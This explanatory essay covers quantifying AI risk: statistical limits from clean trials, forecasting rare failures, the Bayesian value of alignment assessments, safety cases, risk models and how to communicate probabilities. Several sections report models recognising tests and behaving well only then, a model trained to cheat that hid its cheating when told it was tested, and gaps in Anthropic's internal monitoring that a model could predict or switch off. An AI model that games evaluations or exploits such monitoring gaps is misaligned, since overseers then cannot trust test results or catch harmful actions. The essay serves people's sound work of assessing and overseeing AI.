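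The limit is much less reassuring at the scale on which people use these models, because a rate of 1% means 10,000 cases in a million uses. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand uses has a 74% chance of producing no cases in 300 trials, but would misbehave about 1,000 times in a million uses. To support a limit of one case per million uses, the testers would need three million clean trials. If a single case would be a disaster, they would need about 58 million clean trials to limit the chance of any case in a million uses to 5%.

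The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 trials were ten repeats of 30 scenarios, they might provide little more information than 30 independent trials, and the limit would be near 10%. The calculation also assumes that the graders recognise every case. If they miss half, the 300 trials are equivalent to only 150, and the limit doubles to 2%.

### Forecasting beyond the size of the test

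Running 58 million trials by hand is impractical, so some researchers have tried to get more information from each trial. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method for forecasting failures among far more queries than the testers ran. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a query that it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces the behaviour its "elicitation probability". They measure it by sampling many answers or by reading the probability that the model assigns to particular words. If a thousand queries produce no harmful answers in testing, each still has its own small elicitation probability. Some of these are much larger than others, and most of the danger comes from the largest.

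Those largest numbers grow in a regular way. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. In the tests it roughly followed

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten worst queries in the evaluation. The left-hand side is a surprisal. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the surprisal of the worst query to be expected shrinks by the same proportion.

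In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6), and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10^−4). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 2.7 at 10,000 queries (a probability of about 0.2%), 1.8 at 100,000 (1.7%) and 1.2 at a million (6.5%). The testers would almost certainly have seen no failures among their 1,000 queries, yet somebody among a million users would have a query that produces a failure about one time in fifteen.

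The number of queries also matters when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one produces it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and a version of each from before its final training. They fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time. A simpler method, which extrapolated from all the queries instead of the worst few, underestimated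 it 72% of the time.

This method is much better than the rule of three for an assurance about misuse. But it assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the real ones, and that users don't adapt after a refusal, although real attackers do. Most of the tests also measured a stand-in for harmful help, such as the probability of one telling keyword. A fiftyfold average error is tolerable for a forecast of one in a billion, but not for one in a thousand.

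### What a clean alignment assessment is worth

"No evidence of misalignment" needs a different calculation. The model either has dangerous goals or doesn't, and repeating the same test doesn't sample more models. The calculation depends on how often the assessment would have detected dangerous goals if the model had them.

Suppose a reader starts with a 5% probability that the model is misaligned (odds of 1:19), and the assessment raises an alarm for 80% of misaligned models and 10% of safe ones. A clean result then has a probability of 20% if the model is misaligned and 90% if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22, so by Bayes' rule a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment to 1.2%.

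If a misaligned model can recognise the tests and behave well during them, the detection rate falls. If it falls to 40%, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67, and the same clean result leaves the probability of misalignment at 3.4%.

| Detection rate | Probability of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 0% | 5.5% |

If the assessment detects only 10% of misaligned models, they raise alarms no more often than safe ones, so the result doesn't change the probability that a model is misaligned. At lower detection rates, a clean result slightly raises that probability, because safe models are more likely to raise an alarm. For a clean result to lower the probability from 5% to 0.1%, the assessment would have to catch about 98% of misaligned models.

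The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried of its own accord to sabotage safety research. But every model it tested could, when prompted, reliably tell its scenarios from data on real use. AISI concluded that the lack of sabotage attempts was not enough to show that the models would never undermine safety work in practice. It is harder to measure how often models recognise tests without being prompted and act on that recognition.

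An experiment in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* comes closer to measuring the detection rate. The company trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to maximise its score by any means, including cheating. Mowshowitz reports that this model cheated significantly less on a set of coding tasks when the setup described them as a test for cheating, and its written reasoning often explained that not cheating was the desired behaviour there. The same description made no significant difference to the model before this training. The training's effect was therefore harder to detect when the model knew it was being tested. This result comes from one deliberately damaged model that was told outright it was being tested, so it doesn't give a general detection rate.

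Anthropic argues that awareness of testing only partly undermines its alignment assessments. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and a lot more "conditional on dangerous misalignment". His condition is the correct one because the detection rate in Bayes' rule concerns only dangerous models, which have the most reason to behave differently under test. Evidence that typical models behave much the same in tests and in use would help little in estimating that rate.

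In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model's deception capabilities "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence". That may well be right, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. If the detection rate fell from 80% to 40%, a clean result would still lower the odds of misalignment, but the remaining probability would be nearly three times as high.

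Mowshowitz went further in *Claude Mythos*, his review of that model's system card. He argued that a misaligned model could pass every evaluation with fairly simple strategies, provided that it settled on them during training without anyone noticing. He was still confident that the model was as well aligned as Anthropic believed. These views are compatible, because someone can think an assessment would miss most misaligned models and also think that very few models are misaligned. Their low probability of misalignment then comes mostly from the prior rather than from the test result.

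More tests help only to the extent that they miss misaligned models independently. Suppose the probability of misalignment is 5% before testing, aligned models always pass, 30% of misaligned models recognise every test and pass, and each test independently catches 80% of the rest. The probability of misalignment is then 2.3% after one clean test and 1.6% after five. Further tests leave it at about 1.6%, because nearly all the misaligned models that still pass recognise every test.

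Developers can also weaken an assessment, even if the model makes no attempt to deceive, because they know what it will measure and may train towards a good result. Anthropic says it doubts this has happened much. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the same worry in its review of the August report, which Anthropic published inside that report.

### Detection in everyday use

The detection rate depends on Anthropic's monitoring of how its own staff use its models, as well as on testing before release. The August report describes this monitoring in unusual detail. According to Mowshowitz's summary, for most internal users, one automatic monitor checks all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software (programs that let a model carry out tasks by itself). Another monitor also checks the prompts, but covers only a quarter of the potentially consequential actions in the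 most common coding tools. Monitoring samples 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of a model using tools.

A second stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of the categories Anthropic measured, it also discarded most of the real problems. Staff read roughly 50 of the remaining cases a week.

These figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a model takes ten harmful actions, the first-stage monitors flag every one they read, and the filter keeps 45% of real problems. In the part of the company's systems where the monitors read everything, the chance that at least one action reaches a human is 1 − 0.55^10, or over 99%. In the part where they read 0.2%, the chance is about 0.9%.

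Even the higher figure depends on the filter making random mistakes, and Mowshowitz's main concern is that its mistakes may not be random. If the filter discards a whole kind of action as harmless, it discards all ten. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't name these. A METR staff member who attacked the system found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

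### The August report's breakdown of misalignment

The August *Risk Report* divides the risk from misalignment, which Anthropic rated "low", into parts that a reader can try to multiply. It starts with misalignment that arises by itself in training and could cause harm through one of the eight pathways. A form of misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that testing ought to reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. This leaves three kinds: known, unknown pervasive, and unknown context-dependent. For each,

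risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

Anthropic describes most of these factors in words rather than numbers. For example, it claims that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which makes the unmitigated share "somewhat low".

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share unmitigated |
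|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high (already observed) | low | low |
| Unknown, pervasive | very low | no rating | somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | low, for chance and harm together | included in the previous column | low |

Mowshowitz calls the formula "an accounting identity", true by definition and useful only to someone who could measure the factors. For unknown pervasive misalignment, one reader takes "very low" as 10% and "somewhat low" as 33%, and multiplies them to get 3.3%. Another takes them as 0.1% and 10%, and gets 0.01%. Neither reader has misread a word, but their answers differ by a factor of 330 because multiplying the probabilities compounds the uncertainty in each word.

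The breakdown lets readers check Anthropic's conclusion that the three kinds together make a "very low" risk, which a single adjective would not. They can express harm as a fraction of a full catastrophe, count the unrated harm as a full catastrophe, and assume that "low" falls between the other two terms.

If a reader takes "very low" to mean 10%, "low" 20% and "somewhat low" 33%, known misalignment contributes 100% × 20% × 20% = 4%, the context-dependent kind 20% × 20% = 4%, and the pervasive kind 3.3%. The total is 11.3%, which is above the 10% assigned to "very low", so Anthropic's conclusion would not follow from its premises. If the same words mean 0.1%, 1% and 10%, each kind contributes 0.01%. The total is 0.03%, well below 0.1%, so the conclusion follows. A reader who assumes that Anthropic's reasoning is consistent therefore has grounds to prefer the lower numbers, although consistency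 does not show that they are correct.

Mowshowitz accepts several of the claims but is inclined to call the overall risk "medium". He adds that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", so the conclusion rests partly on intuition. He also found the supporting arguments weaker than he had expected, which made him somewhat less confident that the risk was low. This is sound Bayesian practice, because the absence of stronger arguments is evidence of risk if a safe developer would probably have had them to print.

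### Why the claims fail together

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. Anthropic cites tests in which models did poorly at reasoning without writing the steps down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing the right moment to misbehave.

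No factor in the formula measures covert capability, but most of them depend on it. The argument that known misalignment does little harm relies partly on nobody having observed a covert form of it. The argument that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely starts from the claim that Anthropic would have noticed it in earlier models and didn't. The mitigation claims depend on monitors seeing at least one of a model's attempts. If models can hide what they do, Anthropic would have made these observations anyway, and they all stop counting as evidence at once.

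Multiplying factors that share a weakness gives too small an answer, even when the estimate of each factor accounts for that weakness. As an invented example, suppose the first claim has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, unknown pervasive misalignment has a 0.1% chance of occurring and safeguards miss 10% of the harm. If it is false, those figures rise to 5% and 90%.

- Averaging each factor separately gives a 0.59% chance of occurrence and an 18% unmitigated share. Their product is 0.11%.
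- Working out each case whole gives 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 4.5%, or 0.46%.

The second method is correct and gives an answer more than four times as large. Nearly all of the 0.46% comes from the one-in-ten chance that the first claim is false. A reader with little time should therefore focus on that claim and skip most of the others.

The claim is hard to check because the evidence for it comes from evaluations, where a model with strong covert capabilities might conceal them. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so. One of Anthropic's own stated concerns is that it may have misjudged these capabilities.

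The formula also leaves out any danger that nobody thought of. Anthropic claims that its list of eight pathways is sufficient, but Mowshowitz disagrees. He argues that a developer that names eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with each has shown little about a ninth, because it prepared for those eight. They would be a fair sample only if the company had built its defences without them in mind.

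### Confidence in a safety case

Engineers in other industries have had to put numbers on arguments like this. A safety case lays out a main claim, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for those. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how sure a reader should be of the main claim. Their example was "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It rests on the smaller claims that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

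Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, an existing method for building and judging safety cases. Its users first check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that the main claim follows if the supporting claims are true. They then look for "defeaters", which are reasons why part of the argument might be wrong. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to join that search, with the explicit job of finding flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Finally, someone assigns a probability to each of the lowest-level claims and uses these to calculate probabilities for the claims above them, up to the main claim.

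The probabilities came from an adaptation of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. In this version, language models play all the experts, so an outsider can rerun the exercise and read the reasoning, which is seldom possible with a panel of people. But a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, because if the models share an error, it will appear in every rerun.

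Two simple methods combine the probabilities of supporting claims into a probability for the claim they support. The product method multiplies the supporting claims' probabilities, which assumes that the claims are independent. The "sum of doubts" method adds up the chance that each supporting claim is wrong and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a lower bound however the claims depend on one another.

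Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a fragment of the cyber argument with only seven components. To be 95% confident in the fragment's overall claim, a reader would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993^7 is 95.2% and seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. With 95% confidence in each component, multiplying gives 70% overall, and subtracting the total doubt from 100% gives 65%. A full safety case has many more components, and with 50, each would need about 99.9%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about uncertain future events.

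These results apply to an argument in which every claim has to hold. Separate arguments for the same claim can help a lot. If two arguments are each 90% likely to be sound and fail independently, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%. For AI, it is hard to find two that don't both rely on the model being unable to hide.

A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad, so doubt about a safety case also differs from the probability of harm. Barrett and colleagues compare this doubt to the track record of a forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been wrong 5% of the time, a figure that describes the forecasting rather than tomorrow's weather.

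A developer can be more confident in a claim if it makes the claim weaker. "The system poses no cyber risk" is a strong claim that is hard to be sure of. "The chance of damage above $1 billion is at most 2%" is weaker, so the evidence can support it better. It is also more useful to someone deciding what to do, although the developers' reports mostly include neither kind of claim.

### Quantitative risk models

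Producing a sentence of that kind takes a model of how the harm would come about. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure in six steps and developed it mainly on AI-assisted cybercrime:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
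3. Estimate these without AI, as a baseline.
4. Choose measurable indicators, such as benchmark scores, that bear on them.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each estimate.
6. Combine the estimates into a range of total harm.

In one scenario with invented figures, 200 attackers each make 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage, for a total of $20 million a year. If a model that reaches some benchmark score raises the attempts to 8 per attacker and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $48 million, so the model contributes $28 million of damage a year.

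Nobody knows the inputs that precisely, so each expert gives a most likely value and a range. A computer then picks a value at random from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This technique is called Monte Carlo simulation. The spread of the answers supports a statement such as "a 10% chance of more than $100 million in a year". Regulators can compare that with a threshold, which they could not do with an adjective. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, which require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

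The obvious objection is that the inputs are guesses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harms traceable to AI, which makes the models hard to validate. Biological weapons are a partial exception because the absence of recent attacks sets an upper limit, but that limit is weak. By the rule of three, 20 years without an event rules out only rates above about 15% a year. Simulation does not correct bad guesses. It carries forward the uncertainty that the experts admitted to, but if they all left out the same scenario, the final range leaves it out too. A precise-looking output can make people forget this, and an evaluator who wants to slant the verdict can do so as easily with a number as with words.

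Murray and colleagues reply that numbers show where people disagree and that events can prove them wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't move, somebody has to revise it, whereas almost no outcome would disprove a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". Barrett and colleagues found credible figures very hard to produce, but still thought that trying to produce them improved safety cases.

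The reply is persuasive about disagreement but less so about catastrophes, because we can't wait for yearly figures on those. But even when the total can't be tested, the separate factors often can. The two readers whose estimates from Anthropic's words differed 330-fold agree to within a factor of about three on mitigation but differ a hundredfold on the probability of unknown pervasive misalignment, so they can focus their discussion on misalignment. Either reader can also ask the company to test the mitigation figure by planting sabotage in its own systems and counting how much of it the monitors miss. If the monitors catch all of 300 varied and realistic attempts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on the miss rate for sabotage of that kind.

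## Experiments on giving lay readers a number

Someone who has counted clean trials or multiplied the parts of a risk may arrive at a figure such as 1% and want to give it to people who will never see the working. An old argument for giving the number is that a verbal description can be misread. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) give an example in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected people to read that as "not too good", but Kennedy read it as favourable odds and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion.

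A plain "30%" would have prevented that misreading, but a clear number can still be wrong or mislead people in some new way.

### What rounding to words costs

Friedman and colleagues measured how much information forecasts lose when words replace numbers. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The data consisted of 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The volunteers answered in percentages. The researchers rounded each percentage to the middle of the range a word would cover and measured how much accuracy fell.

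They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The table gives the average increase in error for everyone and for the "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers each year.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
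|---|---|---|
| ODNI's seven terms | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal steps | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two steps, as with "we assess" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

A few questions inflate the largest average losses. With seven equal steps, superforecasters' average loss was 40.4%, but their median loss was 10.2%. Still, rounding hurt the best forecasters most, and ordinary forecasters lost very little on the official American scale.

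A safety assurance belongs at the bottom of the scale, where the results were mixed. Among forecasts in the lowest of the seven equal steps (0–14%), rounding raised the superforecasters' error by 86% on average. For forecasters as a whole, it raised the average error by 3.4% but slightly lowered the median error. Under a second scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, rounding improved both.

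The algebra of the Brier score explains how throwing away detail can help. If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (p − f)²

so only the distance between f and p matters. Suppose someone says 1% and the researchers round it to 7%. If the true chance is 1%, rounding makes the forecast worse. If the true chance is anything above 4%, which is halfway between the two, rounding makes it better. Many volunteers who said 1% were evidently too confident. In comments to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. For superforecasters that is right, but the typical volunteer's precise low numbers were worth no more than the word "remote".

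The tournament provides little evidence about the difference between chances of one in a thousand and one in ten thousand. Volunteers answered in whole percentages, on questions that closed an average of 76 days later. Even with finer answers, the Brier score would barely change, since forecasting 0.1% when the true chance is 0.01% adds less than a millionth to the expected score.

Precision seems to be teachable. Volunteers randomly assigned to an hour of training in probability could use finer distinctions, as could those assigned to teams, but education and numeracy barely predicted this ability. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials. A developer's staff could presumably learn too, if they practised on questions whose answers become known within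 months.

### Decisions based on words and on numbers

Officials often object that a number makes a guess look scientific. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) drew three predictions from this objection in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Compared with people who read words, people who read numbers should be more willing to act, or react more strongly to both good and bad odds, or be less willing to wait for more information.

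Researchers gave 407 national security officials and 1,458 people recruited online fictional decisions, such as whether to send special forces to rescue hostages in Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the building, while others read that there was a 65% chance they were there. All participants rated their support for the mission, and for waiting, on seven-point scales.

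All three predictions failed. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Numbers also made the online participants more cautious about acting. In the other group of officials, the overall difference in support was too small to distinguish from chance.

Some of this caution may come from the choice of numbers. Following an official scale, the rescue scenario described harm to civilians as "unlikely" in one version and as a 35% chance in the other. But people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, according to the surveys pooled by Mosteller and Youtz. Participants who read numbers may have been more cautious because the numbers described a riskier mission. That result would still be useful, since it means the words made the mission sound safer than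 the scale's numbers did, but it would not show that numbers make people think harder about risk. The rescue scenario also included no chance below 35%, so it is a poor guide to how people would react to 0.1%.

In a second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves, mostly for factual questions such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than officials who chose from seven phrases. Among online participants, the gap was 11%. People using percentages gave more extreme answers, and their mistakes came from those extreme answers. When the researchers instead converted the phrases using ordinary readers' meanings, the gap shrank to 6% for officials and 4% for online participants. Among people with better than median accuracy, the gap disappeared.

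This result can be reconciled with the tournament, where numbers beat words. The tournament's volunteers all answered in numbers, so it could only show what is lost by rounding a number that somebody has already worked out. The later experiment compared people who thought in numbers with people who thought in phrases, and most of them answered quickly and without practice. Together the results favour numbers when they come from trained forecasters. A developer that suddenly asked its evaluators for a percentage might well get 0.1% from people whose evidence supports only 2%.

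### Percentages, frequencies and "1 in X"

Even a rough number corrects patients' exaggerated impressions of risk. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* reports an experiment in which people who read only a verbal description of a side effect's likelihood gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who read words and numbers together. The difference was larger for low probabilities. If a number replaces "very low", many readers will therefore probably find the risk smaller than they had thought.

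How much smaller depends on how the number is written. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) reports four surveys of 5,520 people in Britain, run in the summer of 2020. In one experiment, participants imagined that they had a certain chance of dying if they caught COVID-19, from 0.1% to 20%. They rated this risk on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk", scored from 0 to 100.

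Readers rated the same risk lowest when it was written as a percentage. For risks of 1% and above, writing it as "x in 100" raised the rating by about 10 points, "x in 1,000" by about 13, and "1 in x" by about 30. At 0.1% the format mattered less, though readers still rated "1 in 1,000" as the most dangerous.

The "1 in X" effect also appears outside medicine. In *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, participants judged an increase in immigration. Their odds of calling it "high" or "very high" were two to four times greater when the rates were written as "1 in X". Ordinary frequencies have a milder effect in the same direction. In the first experiment in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people expected a higher risk of fever from a flu vaccine when they read a frequency instead of a percentage.

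It is less clear which format people understand best. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, recommends natural frequencies, such as "X out of 100 people like you", saying they are consistently easier to understand than percentages. But Freeman and colleagues' participants rated a 12% risk as slightly harder to understand when it was written as 120 in 1,000.

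Natural frequencies help most when a reader has to combine several numbers. In the earlier example, 5% of models are misaligned, and the assessment catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of safe models. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are misaligned and 10 of those pass. Of the 950 safe models, 855 pass. So 10 of the 865 models that pass are misaligned. This is the same 1.2% as before, but the reader can now work it out with only counting and one division.

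In *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis*, 39% of participants solved a probability problem stated in frequencies, against 14% for the same problem stated in probabilities. In a second study the figures were 9% and 2%. Frequencies don't always help. In *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?*, about 14.5% of people solved a computer-security problem whichever format was used. Even in the most favourable of these studies, most participants got the answer wrong, so a lay reader needs the result of the calculation as well as the numbers used in it.

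### Comparisons with other risks

Writers often try to make a small number meaningful by comparing it with a familiar danger. Freeman and colleagues tried this with the chance of dying from seasonal flu, but it did not noticeably change how participants compared the two diseases. The researchers concluded that describing the sort of person who would face a higher or lower risk from the same disease was more helpful than quoting other risks.

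Those descriptions strongly affected readers' judgments, sometimes enough to override the stated number. In one deliberately misleading condition, participants read that an 85-year-old man with two health conditions had a 0.1% risk of death and that a healthy 30-year-old had a 20% risk. They rated the older man's risk as higher, although the stated number was 200 times smaller. Their existing beliefs about who dies from COVID-19 outweighed the number. Readers who already see AI as a menace or as a glorified search engine may likewise give those beliefs more weight than a printed probability.

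Naming the group and the period is a more neutral aid. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design medical decision aids, recommends "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". The second sentence leaves out the group and the period, as Anthropic's ratings do.

### Ranges and trust

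In the last of the COVID-19 surveys, the mock-up results included a range. A 0.1% risk came with a range of 0.01% to 0.3%, and a 20% risk with a range of 11% to 23%. Participants thought the higher risks were more uncertain. This is true in percentage points, since the range for the 20% risk is 12 points wide and the range for the 0.1% risk is 0.29 points wide. But the 0.1% risk is more uncertain in proportion, because the top of its range is 30 times the bottom, compared with about twice for the 20% risk.

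This is a problem for anyone who wants to convey uncertainty about a small probability. The top of a range of 0.01% to 1% is a hundred times the bottom, but a lay reader may see two tiny numbers and conclude that the evaluators know the risk precisely. Writing "we could be wrong by a factor of ten either way" might work better, though Freeman and colleagues didn't test it.

Respondents trusted the information about the 20% risk slightly less than the information about the two smallest risks. The wider range may have caused this, or people may distrust bad news. Because the survey did not compare the same risk with and without a range, it can't show whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust.

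### False precision

In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council said it avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who worked on the tournament study, accepts that false precision can be a problem, but argues that vague categories discard the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters. Her argument applies to numbers that forecasters state themselves, not to numbers that someone else produces for them.

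Suppose a journalist reads that a risk is "very low but not negligible", works out 2%, and publishes it. The next article reports that Anthropic puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%. Anthropic now appears to have made an estimate that the people who wrote its pilot report said they could not agree on. Quoting the original words would have been vague but accurate, whereas the 2% hides the useful fact that the company gave no figure. Some readers will also treat the 2% as fresh evidence from people who saw the tests, when it reflects only the journalist's prior and her opinion of the company.

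The hostage experiment doesn't answer this objection, because its numbers came from the analysts themselves. A better answer is that readers translate the words into numbers anyway. Kent's colleagues each had a private figure for "serious possibility", and nobody could correct those figures until he asked for them. Readers can challenge a published translation if it states a range, the source of the figures, and whose probability it is.

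None of these experiments tested whether readers retain such labels. In the hostage scenario, both versions included a warning that the analysts' judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information, but participants decided with the text in front of them and never had to retell it. In the COVID-19 surveys, people answered comprehension questions while still looking at the result. When asked what they wanted from such a tool, 2,520 of them ranked information about the estimate's uncertainty below both advice on reducing the risk and details of how the score was calculated. An editor with the same priorities would cut the range before the number.

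The labels are therefore a sensible precaution, though how much they help is unknown. They are probably more likely to stay with the number if they are in the same sentence than in a footnote, for the same reason that a range works better beside a word than in a separate table. "A journalist estimates 2%" is harder to misattribute than "the risk is 2%" with an explanation two paragraphs later.

### One assurance in three formats

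After reading Anthropic's "very low but not negligible", the invented journalist put the probability of the narrow event at 2%. That event is a disaster with more than a thousand deaths in which sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is a main cause. Her range might run from 0.5%, the authors' figure in that example, to 4%, her figure before she read the assurance.

She could write the estimate as a percentage: "From Anthropic's published report, I put the chance of such a disaster by February 2027 at about 2%, and probably between 0.5% and 4%. Anthropic gives no figure." This version is the easiest to compare with other risks, and Freeman and colleagues recommend percentages as the main format. But a risk feels smallest as a percentage, and the range looks narrow although its top is eight times its bottom.

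A writer could state the chance as a frequency: "If 1,000 companies each had a model and a report like this one, I would expect about 20 of the models to cause such a disaster by February 2027, and probably between 5 and 40. Anthropic gives no figure." This makes the chance easier to picture, and it would suit a reader who wanted to follow the Bayesian calculation. But the 1,000 companies don't exist. Frequencies for diabetes come from counts of real patients, and a reader could easily assume that somebody has counted the models too.

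The last format would read, "I put the chance of such a disaster by February 2027 at about 1 in 50, and probably between 1 in 200 and 1 in 25. Anthropic gives no figure." This is short enough for a headline, so it is the most likely to lose its labels, and the British evidence suggests that readers would find the risk considerably more dangerous than if it were written as 2%. Someone skimming the range could also take 1 in 200 for the worst case because it has the larger number.

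## What theory says about the words of a conflicted evaluator

The journalist's 2% depended on a guess about how often the company would publish the same words for safe and for dangerous models. Those frequencies depend partly on what the company gains from each verdict. An evaluator is conflicted if it gains or loses from the verdict, whether through pay, access, reputation, liability or ownership. Since the early 1980s, economists have worked out in some detail how much a listener can learn from a conflicted evaluator.

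### One word from two evaluators

Suppose 5% of models are dangerous. An impartial evaluator calls the risk "low" for 95% of safe models and for 10% of dangerous ones, because its tests sometimes miss the danger. Out of 1,000 models, it would call the risk "low" for about 902 of the 950 safe ones and 5 of the 50 dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model called "low" risk is dangerous is 0.55%, down from 5% before the evaluation.

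A conflicted evaluator runs the same tests but risks losing a client whenever it says "high". It says "low" for 99% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones. The models it calls "low" include 35 dangerous ones and about 940 safe ones, so the probability of danger falls only to 3.6%. That is more than six times the risk left by a "low" from an evaluator without the conflict.

The conflicted evaluator can reach 70% without lying, by rerunning a failed test with gentler settings, setting aside an awkward result as inconclusive, or stopping once it has a clean run. A published word scale wouldn't solve the problem, because it fixes the probability range that "low" stands for but not how often the evaluator uses the word for a dangerous model.

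A warning from a conflicted evaluator is stronger evidence of danger than the same warning from an impartial one. The impartial evaluator says "high" for 5% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones, so hearing "high" raises the probability of danger to 49%. The conflicted evaluator says it for 1% and 30%, which raises the probability to 61%, because it so rarely says "high" about a safe model.

These percentages are invented, so they don't show how far a conflicted evaluator would stretch the meaning of a word if readers knew it was doing so.

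### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the listener can't check it. A bare "low" in a risk report is close to this. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that a speaker with a known bias, talking to a rational listener, will in effect report only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in part of the proof and repaired them. The theorem survives.)

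*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides by Dean (2017), derives the intervals for a case that suits safety reports. Risk lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The evaluator knows the risk exactly, and the reader estimates it after hearing the evaluator's word. The reader wants her estimate to equal the true risk, while the evaluator wants it to be 0.1 lower. Each one's loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the one they wanted, and both know this setup.

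The evaluator can't credibly report exact figures in this case. If the reader believed every number, the evaluator would subtract 0.1 from each. The reader would learn to add it back, so the evaluator would subtract 0.2.

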